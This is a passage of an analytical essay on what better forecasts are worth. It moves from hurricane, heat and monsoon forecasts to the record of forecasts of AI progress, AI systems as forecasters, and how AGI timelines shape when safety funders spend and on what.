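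Halving the errors would be a big improvement. The typical error fell from about 1.37°C to 1.08°C over the study's twelve years, and at that rate halving it would take about 35 years. Shrader and Stephan Thies have since led a study that asked professional forecasters how much more accurate they expect forecasts to become. It found that better forecasts could prevent thousands of heat deaths even as the climate warms, according to Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026).

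After subtracting what people spend or give up when they act on forecasts, Shrader and colleagues put the value of halving the errors at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the monetary value of the lives saved. The net value is so much smaller because, as with hurricanes, people who choose well keep adding precautions until another dollar's worth buys only about a dollar's worth of safety. Most of the benefit of the extra precautions therefore just covers their cost.

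### A monsoon forecast 40 days ahead

The hurricane and temperature forecasts covered one to three days ahead. Indian farmers have to decide what to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. For *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with about 1,200 farming households in 250 villages in Telangana. In May 2022 they offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the rains would start, about 40 days in advance. Farmers in another 100 villages got no forecast, and those in the remaining 50 could buy insurance against a late monsoon.

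An early monsoon is usually good for farmers because it gives them a longer growing season. Before giving anyone the forecast, Burlig and colleagues asked each farmer to spread ten beans across periods of about two weeks to show when they expected the monsoon to start. The forecast of an average start was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. It matched what the rest expected.

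| What farmers expected | Change in land farmed | Change in spending on the farm | Change in welfare index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rains | −22% | −9% | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Average rains | −3% | −4% | None |
| Late rains | +21% | +31% | +0.05 standard deviations |

The changes are relative to farmers with similar expectations who got no forecast. Only the 22 percent cut in land, the 31 percent rise in spending and the 0.14 gain in welfare are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But the difference in overall investment between the first and last groups is highly significant (p < 0.001). Farmers whose expectations were already right changed little and gained nothing measurable. Because the other two groups moved in opposite directions, the average farmer's investment barely changed. If the researchers hadn't used the beans to measure expectations, they could easily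 have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

The forecast brought farmers' expectations 26 percent closer to the actual date. Among all farmers offered it, food consumption per person rose by 7 percent and the welfare index by 0.06 standard deviations. Burlig and colleagues point out that a large irrigation scheme in another study achieved a gain of 0.11 standard deviations, at a much higher cost.

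The evidence that farmers ended up better off is weaker than the evidence that they changed their plans. The overall welfare gain was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the rise in food consumption was no longer significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The farmers who expanded had no detectable increase in profits, partly because floods hit many villages in July. Among farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rains harvested 57 percent more than similar farmers without the forecast, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

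The trial also covered only one season, and the forecast was right that year. In tests on data from 1965 to 2015, it was right 73 percent of the time. Farmers who expand because of a wrong forecast could lose money, so the average value over many years may be lower than the trial suggests. The average could also be higher, because a forecast of an unusually early or late monsoon would give more farmers a reason to change their plans.

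*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that combines AI models and is designed around farmers' decisions. In 2025, a government-led program sent the system's forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual dry period early that summer.

### What people say they would pay

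It is much easier to ask people how much they would pay for a better forecast than to measure what it saves them. Molina and Rudik summarize surveys in which households in areas at risk from hurricanes valued recent forecast improvements at a total of about $300 million a year. Molina and Rudik's own estimate is $2 billion for each of the 26 hurricanes after 2007, or about $3.5 billion a year, which is more than ten times the households' figure.

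Any difference in the improvements the two figures cover is unlikely to explain such a large gap. One likely reason is that insurers and the federal government pay for much of the damage, so households don't receive the full benefit of reducing it. People may also find it hard to imagine how a slightly more accurate forecast would change what they do.

Burlig and colleagues measured willingness to pay with real purchases. Farmers offered little for the forecast, about the same as for the insurance, which paid up to $190 after a very late monsoon. The researchers interpret this cautiously, because a farmer might offer little for information she expects to hear from a neighbor. But their survey found no sign that neighbors had learned the forecast, at least in the first season.

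A low price therefore doesn't prove that a forecast has little value. This is one argument for publicly funding forecasts, since a forecaster who can charge only what individual users will pay may earn far less than the forecast saves people in total.

### Estimates that depend on their assumptions

The standard formula for relative value assumes that every miss costs the same. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, since a city still recovering from one storm may suffer more from the next. Suppose two forecasters each miss four storms, and a miss normally costs $100. One forecaster's misses are spread out, so they cost $400. The other's come in two pairs, and the second miss in each pair costs twice as much, so they cost $600. The standard formula would give both forecasters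 the same value because they have the same hit rate.

Olivetti and colleagues also account for users losing trust after repeated false alarms. They used their method to compare two ECMWF systems, one based on physics and one on AI, in cities exposed to dangerous weather. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system was worth more when protection was cheap, because it predicted more of the extreme events, while the AI system was worth more when protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms. More generally, the values depended heavily on assumptions about the cost of protection and how losses build up. Depending on these assumptions, the conclusions often differed substantially from those that accuracy alone would suggest.

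Relative value also doesn't capture how closely the costs that users expect match the costs they incur. A city that trusts its forecasts might set aside $10 million for storm losses and then lose $30 million. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes measuring this match, which it calls decision calibration.

*The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* (Farkas, Linsenmeier et al., 2025) reviewed 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports for the World Bank. It found that estimated benefits could differ by several orders of magnitude, even within a single part of agriculture, energy, transport or disaster management. Most of the studies used theoretical models rather than observations or experiments, and the theoretical studies tended to report significantly larger benefits.

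### What carries over to AI timelines

A funder can't work out what a better AI timeline is worth from any of these dollar figures. Molina and Rudik had 95,263 county-hurricane combinations and could compare counties that had the same weather but different forecasts. A one-off AI milestone allows no such comparison, and nobody knows how much being unprepared for it would cost. AI forecasts could also affect how fast AI laboratories work, whereas a hurricane forecast doesn't change the hurricane's strength.

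Hurricane forecasts save so much partly because officials can respond to them by evacuating people and delivering generators, and the federal government usually pays at least three-quarters of the eligible costs. A minister who learns that a dangerous AI milestone is a year away may have no comparable measures ready.

The monsoon trial is the closest comparison. The farmers had to commit land and money before the monsoon arrived, disagreed about when it would come, and could adjust their plans in small steps. But Burlig and colleagues could tell them that the forecast had been within a week of the actual date in 37 of the past 50 years. AI forecasters have no such record. Even in meteorology, long-range forecasts are often poor or little used. Burlig and colleagues cite evidence that the most widely available forecast of total monsoon rainfall is unrelated to actual rainfall in much of India.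 Molina and Rudik cite a study suggesting that options traders don't take account of forecasts for the coming hurricane season.

Some of the methods would still be useful for AI. Anyone who plans to pay for better timelines could first ask laboratories, funders and ministries what dates they are planning for, as Burlig and colleagues did with the beans. A convincing forecast of 2030 would change little for a laboratory already planning for 2030, but it could change a lot for a ministry planning for 2045 and a funder planning for 2027. The ministry would move its date earlier and the funder would move its date later, so the average date could hide much of the effect.

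The harm from each kind of error needs to be checked for each decision. Forecasts of hurricanes and extreme temperatures did more measurable harm when they underestimated the danger than when they overestimated it. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent error would be a forecast that AI will arrive later than it does. But a laboratory that borrows heavily to buy computing power could lose more from a forecast that is too early.

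Estimates for AI also need to subtract the cost of the precautions. Doing so removed about 90 percent of the apparent benefit in the mortality study. The share for AI could be quite different, but an estimate that counts only the disasters a better forecast would prevent will overstate the forecast's value. For now, any estimate for AI will have to come from a theoretical model, and such models have tended to give the highest values for weather forecasts.

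## How accurate AI forecasts have been, and how much they could improve

The value of better AI timelines depends on how accurate current forecasts are. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but many narrower questions about AI have been resolved. On most of the questions about AI's abilities, forecasters underestimated progress.

### Eighteen months of surprises

Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts made since early 2025 with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate, by Todd's reckoning.

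| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026, 97 percent in 2030 | 40 percent at the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
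| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers, December 2024: median about 2054 | OpenAI announced AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's, so the typical panelist missed by more. The last row covers over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and OpenAI's announcement came about 28 years before their median date. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even this summer, the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 at only 5 percent.

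Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and some of them were Todd's own. But the revenue figures match a separate count, Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), in which the two companies' revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and August. Most forecasters, though, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### What the panels and tournaments found

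The Forecasting Research Institute's own results mostly agree with Todd. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a LEAP survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of those problems.

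A reader of the report pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. The previous best models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck could explain part of the jump on so few problems, but it probably doesn't explain the whole miss, given Todd's higher figure for the same benchmark.

In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the 172 questions that had been resolved. Four of the outcomes were AI achieving high scores on three benchmarks and, in July 2025, a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts 24.6 percent. For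 the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. So their errors about AI didn't come from a general habit of expecting technology to progress slowly, and moving every technology forecast earlier would have made their green technology forecasts worse.

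Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The institute thinks these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

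One group forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, a little high on one test of software engineering, and too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. Todd's "almost everyone" should therefore exclude people who already expected fast progress, at least for benchmarks. But even this group underestimated the revenue of three leading companies, forecasting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

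### The moving dates of AI 2027

Surveyed researchers have greatly revised their dates for the larger milestones. Sarma and colleagues note that, between one survey and the next, the median date moved 13 years earlier for machines outperforming people at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later, then earlier. According to Epoch AI, Lifland's median for AGI was once around 2031. By January 2026, his median for an Automated Coder, which should come before AGI, was early 2032. Updates by Kokotajlo and colleagues and by Lifland and colleagues show that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for that milestone both moved about two years earlier between January and August. The November revision moved the group's dates earlier again. A laboratory that adjusted its plans after every revision would have delayed them in 2025 and then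 moved them up in 2026.

Some of the April revision came from data. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling faster than the group thought, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, that judgment alone brought the forecast date forward by about six months.

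In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the present speedup, U is the speedup that an Automated Coder would bring, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speedup of 2, a final speedup of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. The date is very sensitive to the present speedup. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a speedup as low as 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought this figure was biased downward, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. Even with the same assumptions about the future, these two estimates of the present speedup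 give dates more than two and a half years apart.

The group also estimated in April that events were moving at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and by August it put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive in early 2028 at the 70 percent pace and around the end of June 2027 at the 90 percent pace.

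Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts on this basis. It underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But the people who wrote the scenario also made the pace estimate, and it covers the period before AI takes over AI research. The dates of the scenario's dramatic events depend on how much progress speeds up after that, and being nearly on schedule so far is only weak evidence about the size of that speedup.

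### A shared bias, or one surprise counted many times

If forecasters all tend to underestimate AI progress, users can easily correct for this by comparing old forecasts with events and adjusting new ones accordingly. This correction would save an average of $10 million for the laboratory that skipped its safeguard because it trusted a forecast that was too low. But most of the laboratory's possible savings depend on distinguishing cases where progress will be fast from cases where it will be slow, and the correction doesn't help with that.

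It's hard to tell from the record how much of the error is bias. Todd, whose own forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two trends are equally likely, and expects a benchmark score of 60 percent on the fast trend and 20 percent on the slow one, for an average of 40 percent. If the fast trend continues, her forecast will be too low for this benchmark and every other one that follows the same trend. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore miss ten times in the same direction, which would look like bias. Raising her next forecasts would make them more accurate if progress stayed fast, but less accurate if it slowed.

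Forecasters have underestimated AI progress repeatedly, so they probably have a real bias, at least about benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked at forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, which also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasters made the same error in the 2022 tournament and the 2025 panel. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, her prediction about the length of software tasks already looked too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

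The size and even the direction of forecasters' errors vary with the question, which limits what recalibration can do. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 percent in 2030, but they had already reached 94 percent by September 2026, which Todd counts as more than three years early. The superforecasters' revenue forecast for the end of 2026 was only five months too late, so a correction as large as the FrontierMath forecast needed would have made it absurdly high. Prieto found that forecasters had somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Anyone who learned this in 2023 and lowered their revenue forecasts accordingly would have done even worse in 2025.

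Users could also look for forecasters who can tell in advance whether AI progress will be fast or slow. A quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent on the hard programming problems by 2030, far above the median expert's forecast, and the institute hopes to identify its most accurate panelists and see what else they believe. But someone who always expects fast progress will rank highest whenever progress is fast. To show that they can tell the difference, a forecaster would also have to correctly predict a slowdown, and there have been hardly any recent slowdowns in the growth of AI's abilities to test this on.

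### Why benchmark forecasts are weak evidence about AGI

A forecaster with an excellent record on next year's benchmark scores might still be badly wrong about AGI, because the two forecasts depend on different beliefs. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Their timelines are very different, largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI. Erdil could agree with all of Lifland's benchmark forecasts, see them come true, and still expect AGI to take decades.

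In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected them by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. A funder who listened only to the most accurate quarter of participants would therefore have no better reason to accept one long-run view than another.

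Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that the machine-learning test in the survey gives quick feedback and rarely requires doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. An AI that does well on the test might still be unable to take over the research.

But the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work can be smaller than forecasters think. Todd had expected new mathematical insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. AI had reached 94 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by September 2026, and that month OpenAI announced the solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In mathematics at least, people who took the benchmark seriously would have been less surprised.

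LEAP's experts appeared to give a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many of them had probably misread the question, which was long and complicated and mixed up beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about the panel's accuracy. The institute changed how it described the result but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

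### AI systems as forecasters

While people have been underestimating AI, it has become about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting. An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

The platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a regular contest open to both people and AI systems. In late August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second.

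Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots were about 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points behind in spring 2026, and 0.26 points behind in summer 2026. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, so it still matters which AI forecasters people use.

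Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on the institute's own benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for the fall. The Metaculus results, which use current human forecasts, suggest that the institute was roughly right anyway.

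Another objection is more relevant to timelines. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. Someone who copied the price would have done as well as the best of them. AI timelines often involve questions with no good market price to copy.

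These contests also cover short periods. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, were due to resolve between January and May. Alexander also reports two weaknesses that matter for AI timelines. About a year ago, AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a law would change the chance of some event, and experts think they still trail the best superforecasters on these. They have also underestimated AI progress, just as people have. Both weaknesses would matter to a minister who wants to know how a slowdown would change the date of a dangerous milestone, because that is a conditional question about AI progress.

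### What cheap forecasts do to the cost

According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI makes forecasting worthwhile for decisions that wouldn't justify that expense. Suppose a funder thinks a forecast has a 2 percent chance of changing her mind about a grant, and that the change would be worth $50,000. The forecast is then worth $1,000 to her, which is too little to justify hiring a team but enough to justify buying an AI forecast if it costs $20.

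Low prices also make it practical to ask many more questions. Covering every combination of ten yes/no conditions takes 1,024 forecasts, which is too many for any human panel, but an AI user can simply pay for them. Once AI forecasts are good enough, this could help with the conditional questions governments care about. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI can predict the effects of single changes in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position.

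Averaging more forecasts from AI systems won't remove an error they all share. If every system underestimates the pace of progress, the average of a hundred forecasts will be stable but still too low.

Cheap forecasts also reduce the value that further spending on forecasting can add. Perfect information was worth $14 million to the laboratory when it had no new forecast. If an AI system already supplies the forecast worth $5 million for almost nothing, a human team that produces the same forecast adds no value, and even a perfect forecast could add only $9 million.

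The larger gains will therefore probably come from evidence that no forecaster, human or AI, has yet. One example is the size of the current speedup from AI, which moved the Automated Coder calculation by more than two and a half years. Measuring it properly requires access to the labs, and METR's access to Anthropic was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision.

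## Funders: when to spend, and on what

A charitable funder who wants to make powerful AI safer has to weigh the gains from investing her money and spending it later against the risk that powerful AI arrives first. In 2022 the researcher Tristan Cook estimated how much accurate AI timelines would be worth to such a funder.

### A model of spending over time

This estimate comes from a model in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year she pays for research and for influence over the companies building AI, and the rest of her money earns interest. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget speeds up research only 1.23-fold. Research slowly goes out of date. Influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as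 other groups compete for it.

Research and influence together make the world better prepared for AGI. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Let p(t) be the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and Q(t) the chance that it goes well if it does. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximizes

U = Σ p(t) × Q(t) × D(t),

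added up over all years. D(t) is a discount of 2 percent a year, mainly for the risk that some other catastrophe makes her work irrelevant first.

The best spending schedule depends heavily on the timeline. In the medium-difficulty version, AGI would have had a 10 percent chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. The funder should spend about 30 percent of her money a year until 2030 if the median date for AGI is 2030, about 12 percent a year if the median is 2040, and 10 percent if it is 2050.

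### What knowing the right timeline would add

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared two timelines for AGI. The short one has a median of 2027 and puts three-quarters of its probability before 2030. The medium one comes from Metaculus and has a median of 2039, with a quarter of its probability after 2060. Cook worked out the best spending schedule for each timeline, then how well each schedule would do if the other timeline were right. The first two columns of figures below are Cook's discounted chances of success, and the last is their average.

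| Spending schedule | Short timeline is right | Medium timeline is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 | 0.170 |
| Best for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Best for whichever is right | 0.213 | 0.172 | 0.1925 |

A funder who wrongly believed in the medium timeline could raise her chance of success from 0.178 to 0.213, or by 20 percent, by learning the truth and changing her schedule. One who wrongly believed in the short timeline could raise hers from 0.127 to 0.172, or by 35 percent. (The summary of Cook's post gives 40 and 20 percent for these two cases, which doesn't match the figures in the body.)

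Both percentages are for a funder who was certain about the timeline and wrong. A funder who thinks the two timelines are equally likely can follow the medium schedule and expect 0.175. If she could find out which timeline was right before choosing, she would expect 0.1925. Perfect information, as defined for the earlier one-off decisions, is therefore worth at most 0.0175 to her, a 10 percent improvement. It may be worth less, because a schedule designed for even odds could do better than 0.175.

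Averaging the figures like this is valid because U is linear in the timeline probabilities. For any fixed schedule, the chance of success under an even mixture of two timelines is halfway between its chances under each.

The same method gives an upper limit on the value of perfect information for funders with other starting beliefs. A funder who has to pick one of Cook's two schedules should pick the short one if she is more than 56 percent confident in the short timeline. Perfect information is worth most at 56 percent confidence, where the limit is about 11 percent. For a funder who is 90 percent confident in either timeline, the limit is about 2 percent.

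A 10 percent improvement in a funder's chance of success can be worth a lot of money when her budget is large. In Cook and Corlouer's figures, the funder starts with $4 billion. Having 10 percent more money would raise her chance of success by about 5 percent, and having 50 percent more would raise it by 22 percent. A 10 percent improvement is therefore worth about as much as an extra $900 million, though this conversion is rough, partly because the two sets of results use different timelines.

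Cook also modeled teams, which have people, skills and trust instead of money and can either build these up or use them up on urgent work. A team certain of the wrong timeline could improve its chances by 18 percent if the short timeline was right and by 45 percent if the medium one was. Cook concluded that accurate timelines are worth more in this version. But the medium schedule does fairly well under both timelines, so at even odds perfect information is worth at most about 6 percent. That limit reaches 12 percent for a team that is 77 percent confident in the short timeline.

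### Small changes of mind

Real forecasts rarely establish which timeline is right. Cook found little or no gain when the funder's confidence in the short timeline changed by less than 10 percentage points, and only a very small gain even when it moved from 40 to 60 percent. This fits Radner and Stiglitz's result, since the funder can adjust her spending smoothly.

Forecasters sometimes move further than that. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15 percent to just under 30 percent. A 15-point change in the probability of an event by a given date can correspond to a much bigger change in the weight someone puts on a short timeline. Suppose a short timeline gives a 50 percent chance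 of full automation by that date and a longer one gives 10 percent. Moving from 15 to 30 percent then means raising the weight on the short timeline from about 12 percent to 50 percent.

Even after this change, a funder choosing only between Cook's two schedules wouldn't switch, because 50 percent is below the 56 percent threshold. A funder who could set her spending at any level would probably raise it. Greenblatt also called the new guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", which is a reason not to rebuild a budget around them immediately.

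### How far to trust the 10 percent

The 10 percent limit is calculated exactly, but from figures that are mostly guesses. Users of Cook and Corlouer's model have to supply around 40 inputs, and Cook admitted thinking about some of them for only about five minutes. The $4 billion came from an estimate of donors' wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. The short timeline's median was five years away when Cook wrote and is now next year, so there is little time left for any spending schedule to make a difference.

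The model also mostly ignores safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer expect is its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It assumes the funder can't change when AGI arrives, so it can't value a grant to a group that campaigns for a slowdown. And in Cook's comparison, the funder learns which timeline is right either now or never. If she would find out in two years anyway, learning it now would improve her spending only for those two years, so it would be worth less than the table implies.

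Other models give quite different spending rates. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an earlier model in which the best rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Cook and Corlouer's rate for a 2030 median is about six times as high, but their rates for 2030 and 2050 differ only threefold. When Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent. A funder deciding how fast to spend might therefore learn more from research on what her grants achieve than from a better timeline.

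In 2022 she could also have improved her chances without any new forecast, by spending more. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent of their AI safety money a year. That was less than was optimal in their model for any of the three median dates, so funders who disagreed about the date could still have agreed to spend more. Compared with spending a steady 4 percent, the best schedule at medium difficulty raised the chance of success by 39 percent if the median was 2030, 15 percent if it was 2040 and 12 percent if it was 2050.

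In the model, a late warning is also highly valuable. If the funder learned six months ahead exactly when AGI would arrive, and could spend a tenth of her remaining money before then, her chance of success would be 36 percent higher than with no warning. With a full year's warning and a fifth of the money, it would be 56 percent higher. These gains are much larger than the 10 percent, but they include the benefit of the extra spending. They are also technically flawed, because the model applies different rates of diminishing returns before and after the warning in a way that makes the comparison depend on whether money is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. A funder should plausibly keep some money ready for such a warning, but the model is a poor guide to how much.

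### Leverage

What a funder should pay for also depends on when the milestone arrives. A university course for future safety researchers does little good if AI automates research next year, while a detailed plan for using today's safety techniques may be useless if that happens in 2045. The funder should weight each possible date by its probability multiplied by her leverage, which is how much good her effort would do if the milestone arrived then. A fairly unlikely date can therefore deserve most of her attention if her leverage at that date is high enough.

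People often argue that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon, because few people are prepared and the danger is greater. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor argue that this leaves out how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would then go well than if a dictator would seize power anyway. They therefore multiply two quantities:

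value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without a takeover.

MacAskill and Taylor consider three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimate the chance that a world without an AI takeover would also avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, put people with good enough values in charge, and avoid later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. Multiplying Taylor's estimates gives 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's give 0.044 and 0.068. They differ less on the ratio, which is all that matters for choosing between dates. The future is worth 29 percent more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date on Taylor's numbers, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's.

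Their main worry about 2027 is that AI would improve so quickly that a small group could seize power. For later dates, they worry that China or another authoritarian government would have more influence over the outcome, and both rate 2045 well below 2035.

These ratios imply that if a funder could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good, assuming the two dates are equally likely. If they aren't, the comparison also depends on the probability she gives each date. Suppose full automation will arrive in either 2027 or 2035, and she must choose between a grant that helps only if it arrives in 2027 and one that helps only if it arrives in 2035.

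| Risk reduction from the 2027 grant, compared with the 2035 grant | Probability of 2027 above which the 2027 grant is better |
|---|---|
| The same | 57 to 60 percent |
| Twice as large | 39 to 43 percent |
| Four times as large | 25 to 27 percent |

The ranges reflect the difference between MacAskill's and Taylor's ratios, which moves the threshold by only a few points. Doubling the effect of the 2027 grant lowers the threshold by at least 12 points. A funder who put the chance of 2027 at 50 percent would need to know whether the early grant is twice as effective or only equally effective. Moving her forecast to 45 or 55 percent wouldn't help her decide in any of the three rows.

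MacAskill and Taylor advise experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, they expect a shortage of people rather than money, because new organizations and researchers can't absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly. If automation comes later, funders can build up projects gradually. AI may also improve more slowly, which could give funders longer to pay for large amounts of safety research by AI systems about as capable as people. They tentatively recommend focusing on dates like 2045 for work on making the future better rather than on preventing a takeover.

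MacAskill and Taylor's advice to funders seems stronger now than when they gave it in January, at least for the 2027 scenario. That scenario now ends in about a year, and a new organization could easily spend most of that time hiring. The numbers behind the advice are much weaker. MacAskill and Taylor call many of them guesses, and say they could easily have rated the future highest under short timelines if they had made the estimates on a different day.

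Cook and Corlouer's model includes a version of leverage, because its S-shaped curve makes extra preparation most useful at middling levels of preparedness. If the world is so unprepared that nothing achievable soon would help, funders can be right to save for a late arrival of AGI even while expecting an early one. Cook and Corlouer found this only occasionally. In one example, the median arrival date was 2030, and AGI would have had a 0.1 percent chance of going well if it had arrived immediately.

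### A portfolio across dates

Toby Ord has a very wide timeline, and in his Forethought essay on broad timelines he argues that governments, academics and civil society should hedge by giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date. He argues that their portfolio should include more projects that take five years or longer to produce results, such as founding research fields and organizations, training students, or writing books.

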